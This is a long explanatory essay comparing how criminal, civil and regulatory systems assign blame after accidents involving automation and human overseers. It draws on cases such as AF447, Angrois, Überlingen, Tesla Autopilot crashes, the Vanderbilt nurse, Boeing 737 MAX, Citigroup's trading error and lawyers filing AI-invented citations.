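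In April 2023 a lower court found that Airbus and Air France had both been imprudent but acquitted them because there was "no indisputable link of causality" with the crash, as Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026) reports. Prosecutors appealed ten days later.

The Court of Appeal fined each company €225,000, the maximum, according to its summary of key points (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2026). That is less than €1,000 per company for each person who died. For companies of this size, the conviction matters far more than the fine. The French pilots' union SNPL, whose members would otherwise take the blame, welcomed the decision in *Crash du vol AF447* (2026).

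Both companies said they would appeal to the Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, which reviews how judges applied the law but does not rehear the evidence. Airbus (2026) objected that the ruling contradicts the public prosecutor's submissions and the conclusions of the investigating judges who dismissed the case in 2019. Air France stressed that courts had twice ruled out its criminal liability, according to Newswav's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter*.

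### Who could stand trial

The two courts were judging different kinds of defendant. The AF447 pilots had all died, so French prosecutors could not charge them, but they could charge the companies because French law makes companies liable for involuntary manslaughter. At Angrois the driver survived, but Spanish prosecutors could not charge Adif or Renfe with the deaths. Under Spain's Criminal Code, companies can be convicted only of offences on a fixed list, which does not include negligent homicide. Adif was also a public business entity, and the code exempts such entities from all corporate criminal liability.

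The Spanish judges therefore had to decide whether Cortabitarte personally had committed a crime, for which he might go to prison, rather than whether Adif as a whole had done enough to protect passengers from a distracted driver. A court may reasonably hesitate to jail one manager for a decision that Renfe wanted, Adif approved and existing procedures allowed, but in Spain the only alternative was to convict nobody on the organisation's side.

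French law also treats companies and individuals differently. Under article 121-3 of the Penal Code, ordinary negligence is enough to convict a person who directly causes a death. If the person only helped to create the dangerous situation, or failed to prevent it, prosecutors must prove either a manifestly deliberate breach of a specific safety duty laid down by law or regulation, or a serious fault that exposed others to a particularly grave risk that the person could not have been unaware of. Parliament introduced this protection in 2000, partly out of concern for mayors and other officials facing prosecution over accidents. It does not cover companies, so ordinary negligence is enough to convict a company even when its contribution was indirect.

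| Possible defendant | Spain | France |
|---|---|---|
| Driver or pilot who directly causes a death | Guilty if seriously negligent | Guilty if negligent |
| Manager who contributes indirectly | Guilty if seriously negligent | Guilty only after a deliberate breach of a specific safety duty, or a serious fault involving a grave risk that the manager must have known about |
| Company | Cannot be guilty of negligent homicide | Guilty if an organ or representative was negligent on its behalf, even if its contribution was indirect |

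The contrast is less striking if each country's defendants are imagined in the other's courts. In Spain, Airbus and Air France could not have been charged with negligent homicide. In France, Cortabitarte would have benefited from the stricter test for indirect causes. The Spanish majority's finding that no clear rule required a further study would also have largely answered an accusation that he had deliberately broken such a rule. Prosecutors would have had to rely on a serious fault, perhaps citing Ineco's warning, and prove that he must have known how grave the risk was.

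Under French law, a company can be convicted only if the negligence came from one of its organs, such as its board, or from a representative, which can include a manager with delegated authority over safety. Under the British offence of corporate manslaughter, by contrast, an organisation can be convicted for being badly run. The Cour de cassation has quashed convictions because lower courts had not identified the organ or representative responsible. A manager's ordinary negligence can make the company guilty even if the manager is not guilty under the stricter test for individuals.

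### Duty and causation in the two rulings

The French offence also leaves more room for duties that no regulation spells out. It covers causing death through clumsiness, inattention or negligence, as well as through breach of a duty of care imposed by law or regulation. The Paris court could therefore blame Airbus for the lack of an early explanatory message in the cockpit, which it called a "judicious" precaution, without first finding a rule that required one. The majority in A Coruña gave much more weight to whether the law had required a risk study. If it had asked only what a careful safety director would have done, the engineers' warning and the missing assessment would have counted for more.

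The two courts required certainty about different causal claims. In A Coruña, prosecutors had to show with near-certainty that the omitted study would have prevented the disaster. In Paris, it had to be certain that the companies' faults contributed to a situation in which the disaster could happen. It is easier to be sure that poor training left pilots less prepared than that good training would have saved everyone on board.

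These differences do not fully explain the results, because judges within each country disagreed while applying the same law. In Spain, the trial judge and one of the three appeal judges favoured convicting Cortabitarte, while the other two appeal judges did not. In France, investigating judges dismissed the case in 2019, an appeal chamber ordered a trial in 2021, and the acquittal and conviction followed.

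The evidence also differed, and the case against Air France would have been easier to prove even under identical laws. The airline had reports from crews who had already experienced the failure that led to the crash, while the known case against Adif depended more on engineers' advice and on a study that nobody had done. The missing training was also more directly connected to the fatal mistake than the missing study, because training directly affects what a pilot does in an emergency, while a study helps a driver only if somebody acts on its findings.

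If the pharmacy were in France, prosecutors could charge it even though its patient survived, because French law also makes it a crime for a company or a person to cause serious injury through negligence. The trial results would serve the same purpose as the crew reports, and the pharmacy could escape liability by blaming the reviewer only if the reviewer's mistake was the sole cause. The managers might face charges too. They had seen the system miss blood thinners several times, so they would find it hard to claim they were unaware of the danger.

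In Spain the pharmacy could not be a defendant on a charge of negligent injury, so prosecutors would have to choose whom to charge among the reviewer and the managers. The managers could argue that no law required them to test how many errors a reviewer misses at 32 seconds per review. They could also argue that the reviewer might have missed the blood thinner even if the notes had been on the main screen. If reviewers in tests caught 90% of such errors with the notes there, that would be a strong reason to move them, but it would still leave a one-in-ten chance that this reviewer would have missed the error. A court that demands near-certainty might acquit because of that doubt.

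## Whom do prosecutors charge after automation accidents?

Spanish prosecutors could charge only individuals over the deaths at Angrois. In many other countries, prosecutors can choose between the person at the controls, the managers and the company. In six of the eleven cases below, prosecutors charged only the person using the automation.

| Case | What the automation did | What the person did or missed | Defendants | Outcome |
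|---|---|---|---|---|
| Überlingen mid-air collision, 2002 | Cockpit systems told one crew to climb and the other to descend | Controller noticed late and told the wrong aircraft to descend | Eight Skyguide employees | Four convicted, four acquitted |
| Transrapid test track, Germany, 2006 | Ran a remotely controlled train at high speed | Controllers cleared the train with a maintenance vehicle on the track | Two managers and two controllers | Fines for the managers, suspended sentences for the controllers |
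| Flight AF447, 2009 | Autopilot disconnected | Pilots stalled the aircraft | Airbus and Air France | Acquitted in 2023, convicted on appeal in 2026 |
| Angrois derailment, 2013 | Nothing: automatic braking was off | Driver braked too late after a phone call | Driver and a safety director | Driver convicted, director acquitted on appeal |
| Vanderbilt hospital, Nashville, 2017 | Medicine cabinet offered a paralysing drug after an override | Nurse took the wrong drug and missed the warnings | Nurse | Convicted; three years' probation |
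| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | Never recognised a pedestrian | Operator was looking down | Operator | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' probation |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019 | Software pushed the nose down | Pilots did not know the system well enough to stop it | Boeing and its former chief technical pilot, for fraud | Pilot acquitted; company's case dismissed after an agreement |
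| Tesla, Gardena, 2019 | Car left a freeway at 74 mph and ran a red light | Driver did not brake | Driver | Pleaded no contest; probation |
| Ford, Philadelphia, 2024 | Car did not brake for stationary vehicles | Driver did not respond | Driver | Charged in 2024 with homicide by vehicle |
| Zhejiang, China, 2025 ruling | Car drove with nobody in the driver's seat | Driver was drunk and asleep | Driver | Short detention and a fine |
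| Tesla, Katy, Texas, 2026 | Disputed | Driver did not brake | Driver | Charged with manslaughter |

These are selected, well-known cases. There seems to be no systematic count of whom prosecutors charge after automation accidents, and national statistics are too broad to fill the gap. *China sees drop in traffic cases in 2025, clarifies driver liability* (Cao, 2026) reported that Chinese courts handled over 43,000 traffic-accident crime cases in 2025, but that total does not separate drivers who were relying on driver assistance from ordinary drivers.

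Press coverage distorts the picture of who gets charged, because reporters favour disasters, famous companies and unprecedented events. Suppose prosecutors charge only the operator after 20 accidents, and a company or its managers after five. If the press covers a quarter of the operator cases and all of the others, readers will see five of each and conclude that prosecutors charge the two equally often. Accidents that led to no charges hardly appear, so the table cannot show how likely a prosecution is. It is a better guide to what prosecutors have been able to prove.

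### Drivers who relied on driver assistance

On 29 December 2019, Kevin Aziz Riad was at the wheel of a Tesla Model S in Gardena, California, with Autopilot switched on. The car left a freeway at 74 mph, ran a red light and hit another car, killing Gilberto Alcazar Lopez and Maria Guadalupe Nieves-Lopez. Krisher and Dazio (2022) reported that Aziz Riad appeared to be the first person in the United States charged with a felony over a fatal crash involving a partially automated driving system. A grand jury had already indicted the Uber operator in Tempe, but her car was a prototype meant to drive itself.

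A Tesla engineer testified that nobody had applied the brakes, according to The Truth About Cars' *Tesla Driver Receives Felony For Fatal Autopilot Collision*. The driver, Aziz Riad, pleaded no contest to two counts of vehicular manslaughter with gross negligence, accepting a conviction without admitting guilt. He could have gone to prison for more than seven years, but the judge gave him probation with 90 days of house arrest and 100 hours of community service. He later had to pay $23,000 in restitution. Because of the plea, no jury decided whether trusting Autopilot at the end of a freeway was grossly negligent.

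Prosecutors did not charge Tesla. In the same week as the restitution order, the company recalled more than two million cars to fix the system meant to keep Autopilot users attentive, according to Fortune (2023). Lorena Ochoa, whose spouse died in the crash, told reporters that both Tesla and the driver should face harsher consequences (Carrier Management, 2023). The recall supports her complaint about the design, but it does not prove that a better attention check would have made this driver brake.

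The Philadelphia case raises a similar problem of causation. On 3 March 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using the hands-free system BlueCruise hit a stationary car on a motorway, and two people died. Prosecutors charged the driver, Dimple Patel, with involuntary manslaughter and homicide by vehicle while driving under the influence (ABC News, *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged with*). Her lawyer argued that Pennsylvania law requires a court to find a causal link with the driver's intoxication (Associated Press, *Philadelphia woman who was driving a partially automated Mustang Mach-E charged with*, 2024). Automation makes that link easier to contest, because a sober driver who trusted the system might have hit the same car.

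In March 2026, federal investigators at the NTSB attributed the crash mainly to alcohol and to distraction, probably by a phone. Their report, *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode and Stationary*, also lists Ford's design as a contributing factor because it let the car travel about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. Another driver, just ahead of the Ford, had swerved around the stopped vehicles, then lost control and hit the barriers. The obstruction was evidently visible to an attentive driver but hard to avoid safely.

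Michael David Butler was charged with manslaughter in Texas after his Tesla crashed into a house in Katy in June 2026 and killed Martha Avila, aged 76. He told police that the car was in Full Self-Driving mode, but a Tesla vice president said he had overridden the system by flooring the accelerator. According to Reuters' *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter over crash into Texas home* (2026), Butler said he had changed the music during a delivery run and eventually "passed out". The car reached 73 mph, more than twice the limit, and nobody touched the brake in the last minute. Tesla has an interest in its account, so an independent expert needs to examine the car's data. Even if Tesla is right, manslaughter in Texas requires recklessness, and a driver who lost consciousness without warning may not have been reckless.

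In February 2026, China's Supreme People's Court published a "guiding case" on driver assistance for lower courts to follow. A man named Wang was drunk when he switched on his car's driver assistance. He had fitted a device that imitated hands on the steering wheel, and he fell asleep in the passenger seat (The Star's *China top court says drivers responsible despite autonomous technology* (2026)). The car eventually stopped and blocked the road. A court sentenced him to one month and 15 days in detention and fined him 4,000 yuan, about $580, for dangerous driving, according to China Daily (2026). According to Cao, the Supreme People's Court held that people who switch on driver assistance are still performing the driving task, even if they bypass the monitoring and are not physically in control.

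Wang's guilt was easy to establish because he was drunk and had deliberately defeated the check on his attention. His case is therefore a poor guide to how a court would treat a sober driver who glanced away for five seconds. The Internet Info Agency (2026), a trade news site, reported that another drunk driver received the same detention and fine as Wang. He had slept for over 100 kilometres before his car stopped in a motorway lane and caused a collision that injured several people. If that report is accurate, the injuries did not increase his criminal sentence, although he also had to pay compensation.

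### A nurse and a medicine cabinet

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, nurses take drugs from computerised cabinets, normally after a pharmacist has approved the doctor's order. On 26 December 2017, a nurse, RaDonda Vaught, went to get the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a claustrophobic 75-year-old patient who needed a scan. A pharmacist had approved the order ten minutes earlier. Vaught typed "VE", but the cabinet listed the drug under its generic name, midazolam. She used an override that unlocked many more drugs, typed "VE" again and took vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles, including those needed for breathing. She injected Murphey with it and left. Murphey died the next day.

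Prosecutors charged Vaught with reckless homicide and argued that the override was reckless. According to KFF Health News' *In Nurse’s Trial, Investigator Says Hospital Bears ‘Heavy’ Responsibility for Patient Death*, a prosecution witness weakened that argument. The witness, a former Vanderbilt nurse, testified that all the hospital's nurses were experiencing delays at the cabinets in late 2017 and could use overrides to get around them. Vaught had told the nursing board that nurses did so every day.

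Missing the warnings on the drug itself was harder to excuse. According to Consultant360's *Legal Pearls*, prosecutors pointed to several "red flags", including a red cap marked as a paralysing agent. Vecuronium is also a powder that a nurse must mix with liquid, whereas Versed comes as a liquid. The jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide, the lesser offence, and of gross neglect of an impaired adult. The homicide verdict suggests that the jurors thought she had failed to notice the danger rather than knowingly taken the risk. She faced up to eight years in prison but received probation, and hundreds of protesters outside the court cheered the sentence (KFF Health News' *No Prison Time for Tennessee Nurse Convicted of Fatal Drug Error*).

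Nobody charged the hospital, Vanderbilt. It had not reported the error to regulators, although the law required it to, and had told the medical examiner that Murphey died of natural causes. An anonymous tip revealed the error. A state investigator, Ramona Smith, testified that the health department believed Vanderbilt "carried a heavy burden of responsibility" but thought it could discipline the hospital only for gross negligence. Smith had investigated only Vaught's error, so her investigation was very unlikely to produce a case against anyone else.

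Unlike Vaught, the pharmacy's reviewer used the screen as the managers intended and did not bypass any control. This difference is important because an override gives prosecutors a deliberate act by an identifiable person at a known time, even if everyone on the ward does the same thing.

### Why one person is easier to convict

A prosecutor could link Aziz Riad to the Gardena crash through a short chain of causes, because he could have pressed the brake and did not. To convict Tesla, the prosecutor would have had to prove that a stricter attention check would have made Riad look up in time, and that Tesla should have known this before the crash.

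Evidence against the individual operator was also easier to gather. Cars record speed and braking, the camera in Tempe filmed the operator's eyes, and the medicine cabinet logged the override. Few organisations keep equally precise records of how they chose a workload or an interface. Emails and minutes may help, but a prosecutor has to know which decision to investigate, demand the documents and perhaps argue with the company's lawyers over which are confidential.

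Fault is also easier to prove against a driver than against a company, because it depends on one person's state of mind. Jurors can decide whether a driver was watching the road. To convict a company, most rules on corporate criminal liability would require them to find that an employee or manager was guilty, and that person may have known only part of what made the system dangerous.

Jurors understand that drivers must stop at red lights and that nurses must check the name on a drug before giving it, and they can see when somebody has broken one of these rules. Few rules limit how many prescriptions a reviewer may approve in an hour, so a prosecutor who accuses the pharmacy's managers would need experts to explain why 32 seconds was too little time for a review, and the defence would hire its own experts.

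Individuals also have strong reasons to plead guilty. A driver who faces seven years in prison may reasonably accept probation rather than risk a trial, and the plea spares the prosecutor from answering evidence about the employer or manufacturer. All these advantages would exist even if the organisation deserved most of the blame.

### One controller on the night shift

Prosecutors did charge managers after the Überlingen collision. On the night of 1 July 2002, Peter Nielsen was alone on duty for the Swiss air traffic control company Skyguide while a colleague took a break. Maintenance work had impaired his equipment and cut off the main telephone line, so German officials could not reach him to warn him that a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were converging over southern Germany. Nielsen noticed late and told the Russian crew to descend only 44 seconds before the collision.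 The Russian jet's collision-avoidance system instructed its crew to climb, while the cargo plane's system instructed its crew to descend. The Russian crew obeyed Nielsen, and the planes collided, killing all 71 people aboard.

A man who had lost his wife and two children stabbed Nielsen to death in 2004. Three years later, a court in Bülach, near Zurich, tried eight other Skyguide employees for negligent homicide. Swissinfo's *Four Skyguide employees found guilty* reports that some of them blamed Nielsen for ignoring procedures. The court nevertheless convicted three managers because they had tolerated single-controller shifts that were incompatible with air safety rules. They also knew that the repairs would make the controller's work harder. The managers received suspended 12-month sentences, and a maintenance project leader had to pay 13,500 francs. The court acquitted the other four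 defendants.

According to The Irish Times' *Air traffic managers convicted over 2002 collision*, Judge Rainer Hohler said none of the accused could excuse themselves by arguing that somebody else might have prevented the disaster. The court thought a second controller would have prevented it. Skyguide knew it was leaving one person without backup, just as the invented pharmacy knew about the notes and the quota, but Skyguide's managers had also broken a staffing rule. Prosecutors could not charge the company itself, because Switzerland introduced corporate criminal liability only in October 2003.

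Nielsen's death probably made it easier for the court to concentrate on the managers, but it cannot explain the convictions. Both pilots also died when a Crossair flight crashed near Zurich in 2001, killing 24 people in all. Prosecutors accused six former managers of encouraging pilots to flout safety rules, but the court called the allegations unfounded and acquitted all six (Swissinfo's *Managers acquitted in Crossair trial*). The case against Skyguide's managers concerned one practice that was in force on the night of the crash, whereas the Crossair prosecutors relied more on the airline's general culture.

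Prosecutors can also charge both managers and operators. After the 2006 Transrapid crash in Germany, which killed 23 people, a court fined two managers of the test track. The two controllers who had cleared the train stood trial later. The presiding judge called their mistake "not a criminal but a momentary error" but still convicted them and gave them suspended sentences of 12 and 18 months, according to DW's *A momentary lapse*.

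Earlier warnings can strengthen a case against an organisation, as the crew reports did against Air France. But failing to act on them has to be a crime, as it can be under the French and British manslaughter offences for companies. In Tempe, the prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber despite ample evidence of shortcuts.

### Boeing and its pilot

The Boeing 737 MAX crashes seem at first to have everything a prosecutor would need for a case against a company. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor wrongly indicated that the nose was too high. All 346 people on board died. The Fifth Circuit's *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026) attributes the crashes to the pilots' unfamiliarity with Boeing's changes to the system. According to Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe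 at any AUC*, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities. They say the company assured regulators that the system had worked well in a military aircraft, although the MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about.

American federal law has no general offence of corporate manslaughter, and the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiracy to defraud the United States, alleging that two employees had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS. In January 2021, Boeing admitted responsibility and agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement in return for a deferred prosecution, under which the department would drop the charge if the company met the agreement's terms.

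Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot, was the only Boeing employee to face charges. Prosecutors accused him of misleading the regulator about how much training pilots would need. Koenig's *Former Boeing test pilot found not guilty of deceiving FAA* reports that jurors took less than two hours to acquit him on four counts of wire fraud in March 2022. One juror suggested that the real problem was a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication", according to the aviation magazine *Flying*. The acquittal did not clear Boeing, which had already admitted its part. But jurors may not believe that one employee's deception explains a disaster when the evidence points to a failure involving many people.

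In May 2024 the Department of Justice decided that Boeing had broken the 2021 agreement by failing to run an adequate programme to prevent fraud. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, according to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal in December 2024. The department next negotiated an agreement not to prosecute, and O'Connor dismissed the case in November 2025, although he agreed with the victims' lawyers that the new deal "fails to secure the necessary accountability" for safety, as FlightGlobal reported. The families appealed, but the Fifth Circuit held that the law on victims' rights gave it no power to review the merits of the dismissal.

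### How US prosecutors decide whether to charge a company

When deciding whether to charge a company, federal prosecutors weigh factors listed in the Justice Manual, the Justice Department's internal rulebook. They consider how serious and widespread the wrongdoing was, whether the company has a record of misconduct, whether it came forward and cooperated, and what it has done to repair the harm. They also consider whether prosecuting individuals or leaving the matter to a regulator would be enough, and whether a conviction would hurt employees, customers or others who did nothing wrong.

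Boeing's agreement reflects several of these considerations. The company promised to pay or invest more than $1.1 billion, including another $445 million for the victims' families. According to Fortune (2025), a conviction could have jeopardised Boeing's status as a federal contractor, and the department argued that a jury might acquit the company and spare it further punishment. The families received money they might not have received after an acquittal. But a driver or nurse can't offer anything comparable, and no government depends on any one of them as a contractor. The department also now prefers to charge a company only when it can charge an individual too, which makes corporate cases even less likely.

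Prosecutors consider whether a company had an effective compliance programme, both at the time of the offence and when they decide on charges. This factor matters particularly to organisations that rely on human oversight. The department's guidance, *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, directs prosecutors to examine whether the programme is well designed, has enough resources and authority, and works in practice. The Criminal Division added questions about AI in September 2024. Prosecutors can now ask how a company monitors its AI systems, how quickly it can correct their bad decisions, how it trains staff to use them and who is accountable for them. They can also ask "What baseline of human decision-making is used to assess AI?", which is the question closest to human oversight.

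A sensible answer from the pharmacy would include how many dangerous prescriptions a reviewer catches at 32 seconds each, how that compares with a pharmacist working without the AI system, and what the managers did about the difference. It would be a poor answer to say only that reviewers were told to "review carefully". However, the guidance does not set a maximum workload or a minimum catch rate. It mainly addresses whether a company obeys criminal law, so prosecutors may pay more attention to AI-generated fraud than to tired reviewers. It also does not bind state prosecutors, who would handle most cases involving deaths.

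Even so, the guidance gives managers a reason to test their oversight, even though the results may be used to prove what they knew. A company that finds a weakness and fixes it promptly can use those results to argue for leniency. The pharmacy's managers would gain little from this argument, because they saw the errors in trials and launched without changing anything.

### Does prosecution stop people reporting mistakes?

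Many safety investigators object to prosecuting honest mistakes because they need people to admit them. A controller who expects to be prosecuted is safest saying nothing, and the next crew may then meet the same danger without warning. The international rules for air accident investigations therefore restrict the use of witness statements and cockpit recordings for other purposes.

Vaught's case illustrates this worry. When a colleague noticed that the drug was vecuronium, Vaught told the doctors what she had done. She lost her licence and got a criminal record, while the hospital, which had concealed the error, was not punished. Vaught now gives talks about hospital safety and argues that fear of talking about mistakes kills patients. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Nurse convicted in patient's death turns fatal drug error into a cautionary* (2026), her prosecution led Kentucky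 to pass a 2024 law giving health workers immunity for mistakes at work. The law excludes gross negligence, so it might not have protected Vaught, whose conviction required a gross departure from reasonable care.

Denmark offers some evidence that people report more when they feel safe. In 2001 it gave air traffic controllers confidentiality and immunity if they promptly reported their own errors, and reports rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The same reform made reporting compulsory, so the increase cannot be attributed to immunity alone. The increase also does not show how much one prosecution would reduce reporting in a system that normally protects people.

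Defenders of Vaught's prosecution reply that a hospital can improve its systems and still expect nurses to read labels. ICD10monitor's *Experts Pile on the Case of Convicted Nurse* argues that the need for improvement does not affect whether society may hold a professional responsible for conduct far below accepted standards. It accepts that Vanderbilt's administrators may share responsibility, but says that none of them prepared or gave the drug. That argument gives too much weight to who was closest to the patient. By the same reasoning, Skyguide's managers would not have been convicted, because they were not in the control room.

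Prosecution can expose facts that an organisation wants to hide. Vanderbilt's settlement prevented Murphey's family from speaking publicly, but the criminal case put the details on record. The two largest cabinet manufacturers have since updated their machines as a medication-safety institute recommended, and one change requires nurses to type more than two letters to find a drug. However, a regulator with the power to investigate and publish its findings could expose such facts without putting a nurse on trial.

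The Danish protection did not cover accidents, so prosecutors could still bring charges when somebody was hurt. Under a similar rule at the pharmacy, a reviewer who realised they had just approved a dangerous prescription could call the patient and report the error without fear of prosecution. The managers would then learn about the notes from a near miss instead of an injury. The rule would help less if the reviewer realised the mistake only after the patient had taken the painkiller, because an immediate call might still limit the harm but would also be a confession.

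## How is blame divided outside criminal law?

A criminal court must convict or acquit each defendant on each charge, so it can convict an overseer, a company or both, but it cannot divide guilt between them by percentage. A civil court that awards compensation can give each party a percentage because it is dividing a sum of money. Regulators and professional bodies can choose from a range of penalties, and can penalise a firm without deciding whether anyone in it committed a crime.

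Under comparative fault, a civil court gives each party a percentage of the responsibility for a harm and divides or reduces the damages to match. Under vicarious liability, an employer also has to pay for wrongs its employees commit at work.

Suppose the online pharmacy's patient wins $1 million, and the jury assigns 50% of the fault to the managers who designed the job, 30% to the software firm and 20% to the reviewer. In a state where each party pays only its own share, the software firm owes $300,000. The pharmacy owes $500,000 for its managers' fault and $200,000 for its reviewer's. If the jury had put the pharmacy's whole 70% on the reviewer, the pharmacy would still owe $700,000. A claim for compensation can therefore end without anyone deciding how much of the fault was the reviewer's. In England, the patient could collect the full sum from either company, and the two companies would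 settle the shares between themselves.

The percentages matter more when the overseer is not an employee, as when a customer supervises a car.

### A dropped phone in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone. He bent down to look for it and went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Claims Journal, 2026). The car hit an SUV on the shoulder whose two occupants were standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, suffered serious injuries, according to *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* (2025), an account of the case by the law firm Hanson Bridgett.

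McGee settled with Angulo and Benavides Leon's family, so Tesla was the only defendant at the trial in Miami. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and warned them better about its limits. Tesla blamed McGee because he had been pressing the accelerator, which it said overrode Autopilot.

Tesla's advertising made it harder to put all the blame on the driver. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* describes a 2016 commercial that the judge mentioned when she allowed the case to go to a jury. In it, Tesla told viewers that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", and it later emerged that the company had staged the footage. A company that tells customers this can less easily claim that it didn't expect a driver to stop watching the road.

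On 1 August 2025, the jury valued the plaintiffs' losses at about $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla. Florida law requires each party to pay only its own share of the compensation.

| Item | Calculation | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| McGee's share of the compensation | 67% of $129 million | About $86.4 million, which Tesla does not owe |
| Tesla's share of the compensation | 33% of $129 million | About $42.6 million |
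| Punitive damages against Tesla | Set separately by the jury | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $42.6 million + $200 million | About $243 million |

More than four-fifths of the $243 million Tesla owed was punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant and deter others, so the total is a poor guide to how the jurors divided the fault. If they had assigned Tesla only 10% of the fault and kept the punitive damages the same, it would still have owed about $213 million. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial, according to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*.

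In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to set the verdict aside, ruling that the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, asks that court to throw out the verdict and to reject any duty to fit "non-standard automotive features". The Washington Legal Foundation, a pro-business legal group, challenges only the punitive damages, arguing in *Benavides v. Telsa, Inc* (2026) that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment.

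Electrek reported that Florida's attorney general, supported by Alabama's and Georgia's, also sided with Tesla. The three argue that Florida law limits punitive damages to three times the compensation. If that means Tesla's own share of the compensation, the limit is about $128 million and the jury awarded too much. The award would be well within the limit of about $387 million that results from using the full $129 million. The appeal was still pending in August 2026.

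Two California juries cleared Tesla in earlier Autopilot trials in 2023, so one verdict in Miami does not mean that jurors will usually blame the manufacturer. But the Miami jurors could find the driver mostly at fault and still hold the manufacturer liable. The criminal court in the case of the fatal Tesla crash in Gardena never had to consider the manufacturer's share of the blame, because prosecutors charged only the driver.

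### 711 warnings in one window

British regulators penalised only the firm for another costly lapse. On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets, the bank's London trading arm, wanted to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the box for the number of units instead of the box for their value, which created an order worth $444 billion. No AI was involved, and the software was there partly to catch human errors. But the firm also relied on people to read warnings and watch screens, as overseers of AI systems do.

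According to the Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), which explains the fine, the trader first checked a field that normally displays an order's total value. The field's price feed had failed, so the software multiplied the quantity by minus one and displayed -58,000,000. The trader expected to see 58 million and carried on. Other fields on the same screen displayed the correct value, but the trader did not look at them.

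A window then opened with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible. The software did not require the trader to scroll through the rest, which filled about 40 screens. Sixty-five were hard blocks, which no trader could override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The soft warning about the order's total size was at the bottom of the list and gave no figure because of the missing price data. A final window gave the correct total for what remained of the order, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

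Automatic controls stopped or suspended most of the order, but the system sold $1.4 billion of shares over the next 14 minutes before the trader noticed and cancelled the rest. Several European share indices fell sharply for a few minutes, and the firm lost $48 million.

The trader had several chances to catch the mistake, and the last window showed it clearly. Yet both regulators concentrated on what the firm had built. The FCA called the alert window "poorly designed" because it mixed every kind of warning in one list and let traders dismiss the soft warnings unread. It said a good alert makes a trader pause and reflect. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which is responsible for the safety of large financial firms, adds in its *Final Notice* (2024) that traders could click through the warnings "with ease". People learn to dismiss a warning they often see for harmless reasons. The notice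 also reports that, after a smaller incident in November 2020, a trader said the window often appeared because of problems with market data.

The FCA thought the most important failing was the lack of a hard block on the total value of a basket of shares. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, and it would have cancelled the whole order. The London firm added one 11 days after the incident. That speed suggests the block was cheap to add, although a firm under investigation also has good reason to hurry.

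Human monitoring failed too. The desk that should have watched the order was short of staff, and one post had been vacant for a year. That morning its staff were on leave, and the desk covering for them did not escalate 284 alerts about unusually large orders. A third team's software filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed a warning 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the order, then waited four hours before following up.

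The firm had reason to expect an error like this. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks, and warned that erroneous orders might disrupt the market. The Prudential Regulation Authority had also repeatedly criticised the firm's controls, and it thought the failures were more serious because of these warnings.

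The FCA fined the firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, about £61.6 million in all. Both fines are after a 30% discount for settling early. The FCA started its calculation from the revenue that the desks using this software had earned since May 2013, when New York got its hard block. In effect, it fined the London firm for the nine years it lacked a safeguard that its group already had.

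Neither notice names or penalizes the trader. The regulators were enforcing rules about how firms must run their business, so this doesn't show that they thought the trader blameless. The Prudential Regulation Authority described the trader's input error as the immediate cause but still held that the firm's controls should have stopped the order.

### Lawyers who file invented cases

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions, or quotations from real ones, and lawyers regularly submit them to judges without anyone having checked them. The columnist Mukunda (2026) reports in *Sullivan & Cromwell Legal Snafu Shreds AI's Hype* that a database of such incidents grew from about 90 entries to 1,333 in a year. Many of the entries concern small firms or people without a lawyer. Some of the growth may come from judges and opponents looking harder, but an increase that large probably has other causes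 too.

In 1989, the US Supreme Court held that Rule 11 of the federal court rules let judges punish a lawyer who signed a baseless document, but not the lawyer's firm. A 1993 amendment made firms jointly responsible except in unusual circumstances. The signing lawyer still has a personal duty to check the document, but courts now also have to decide who else, if anyone, to hold responsible.

Two law firms were penalized in *Lacey v. State Farm*, an insurance dispute in the US District Court for the Central District of California (2025). A lawyer at Ellis George used AI tools to prepare an outline for a brief and sent it to colleagues at K&L Gates without mentioning the AI. They copied the research into the brief without asking where it came from. About nine of the 27 citations were wrong, and at least two of the cases did not exist.

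Michael Wilner, a retired judge whom the court had appointed to handle disputes over evidence, could not find two of the cases and emailed the lawyers. They removed those two and refiled the brief with about half a dozen errors still in it. Wilner thought this was perhaps the worst part, because they had received a specific warning and checked nothing else. He called the affair "a collective debacle", refused to consider the briefs and ordered the firms to pay $31,100 between them. He did not penalise any individual, partly because the lawyers had admitted their mistakes and apologised.

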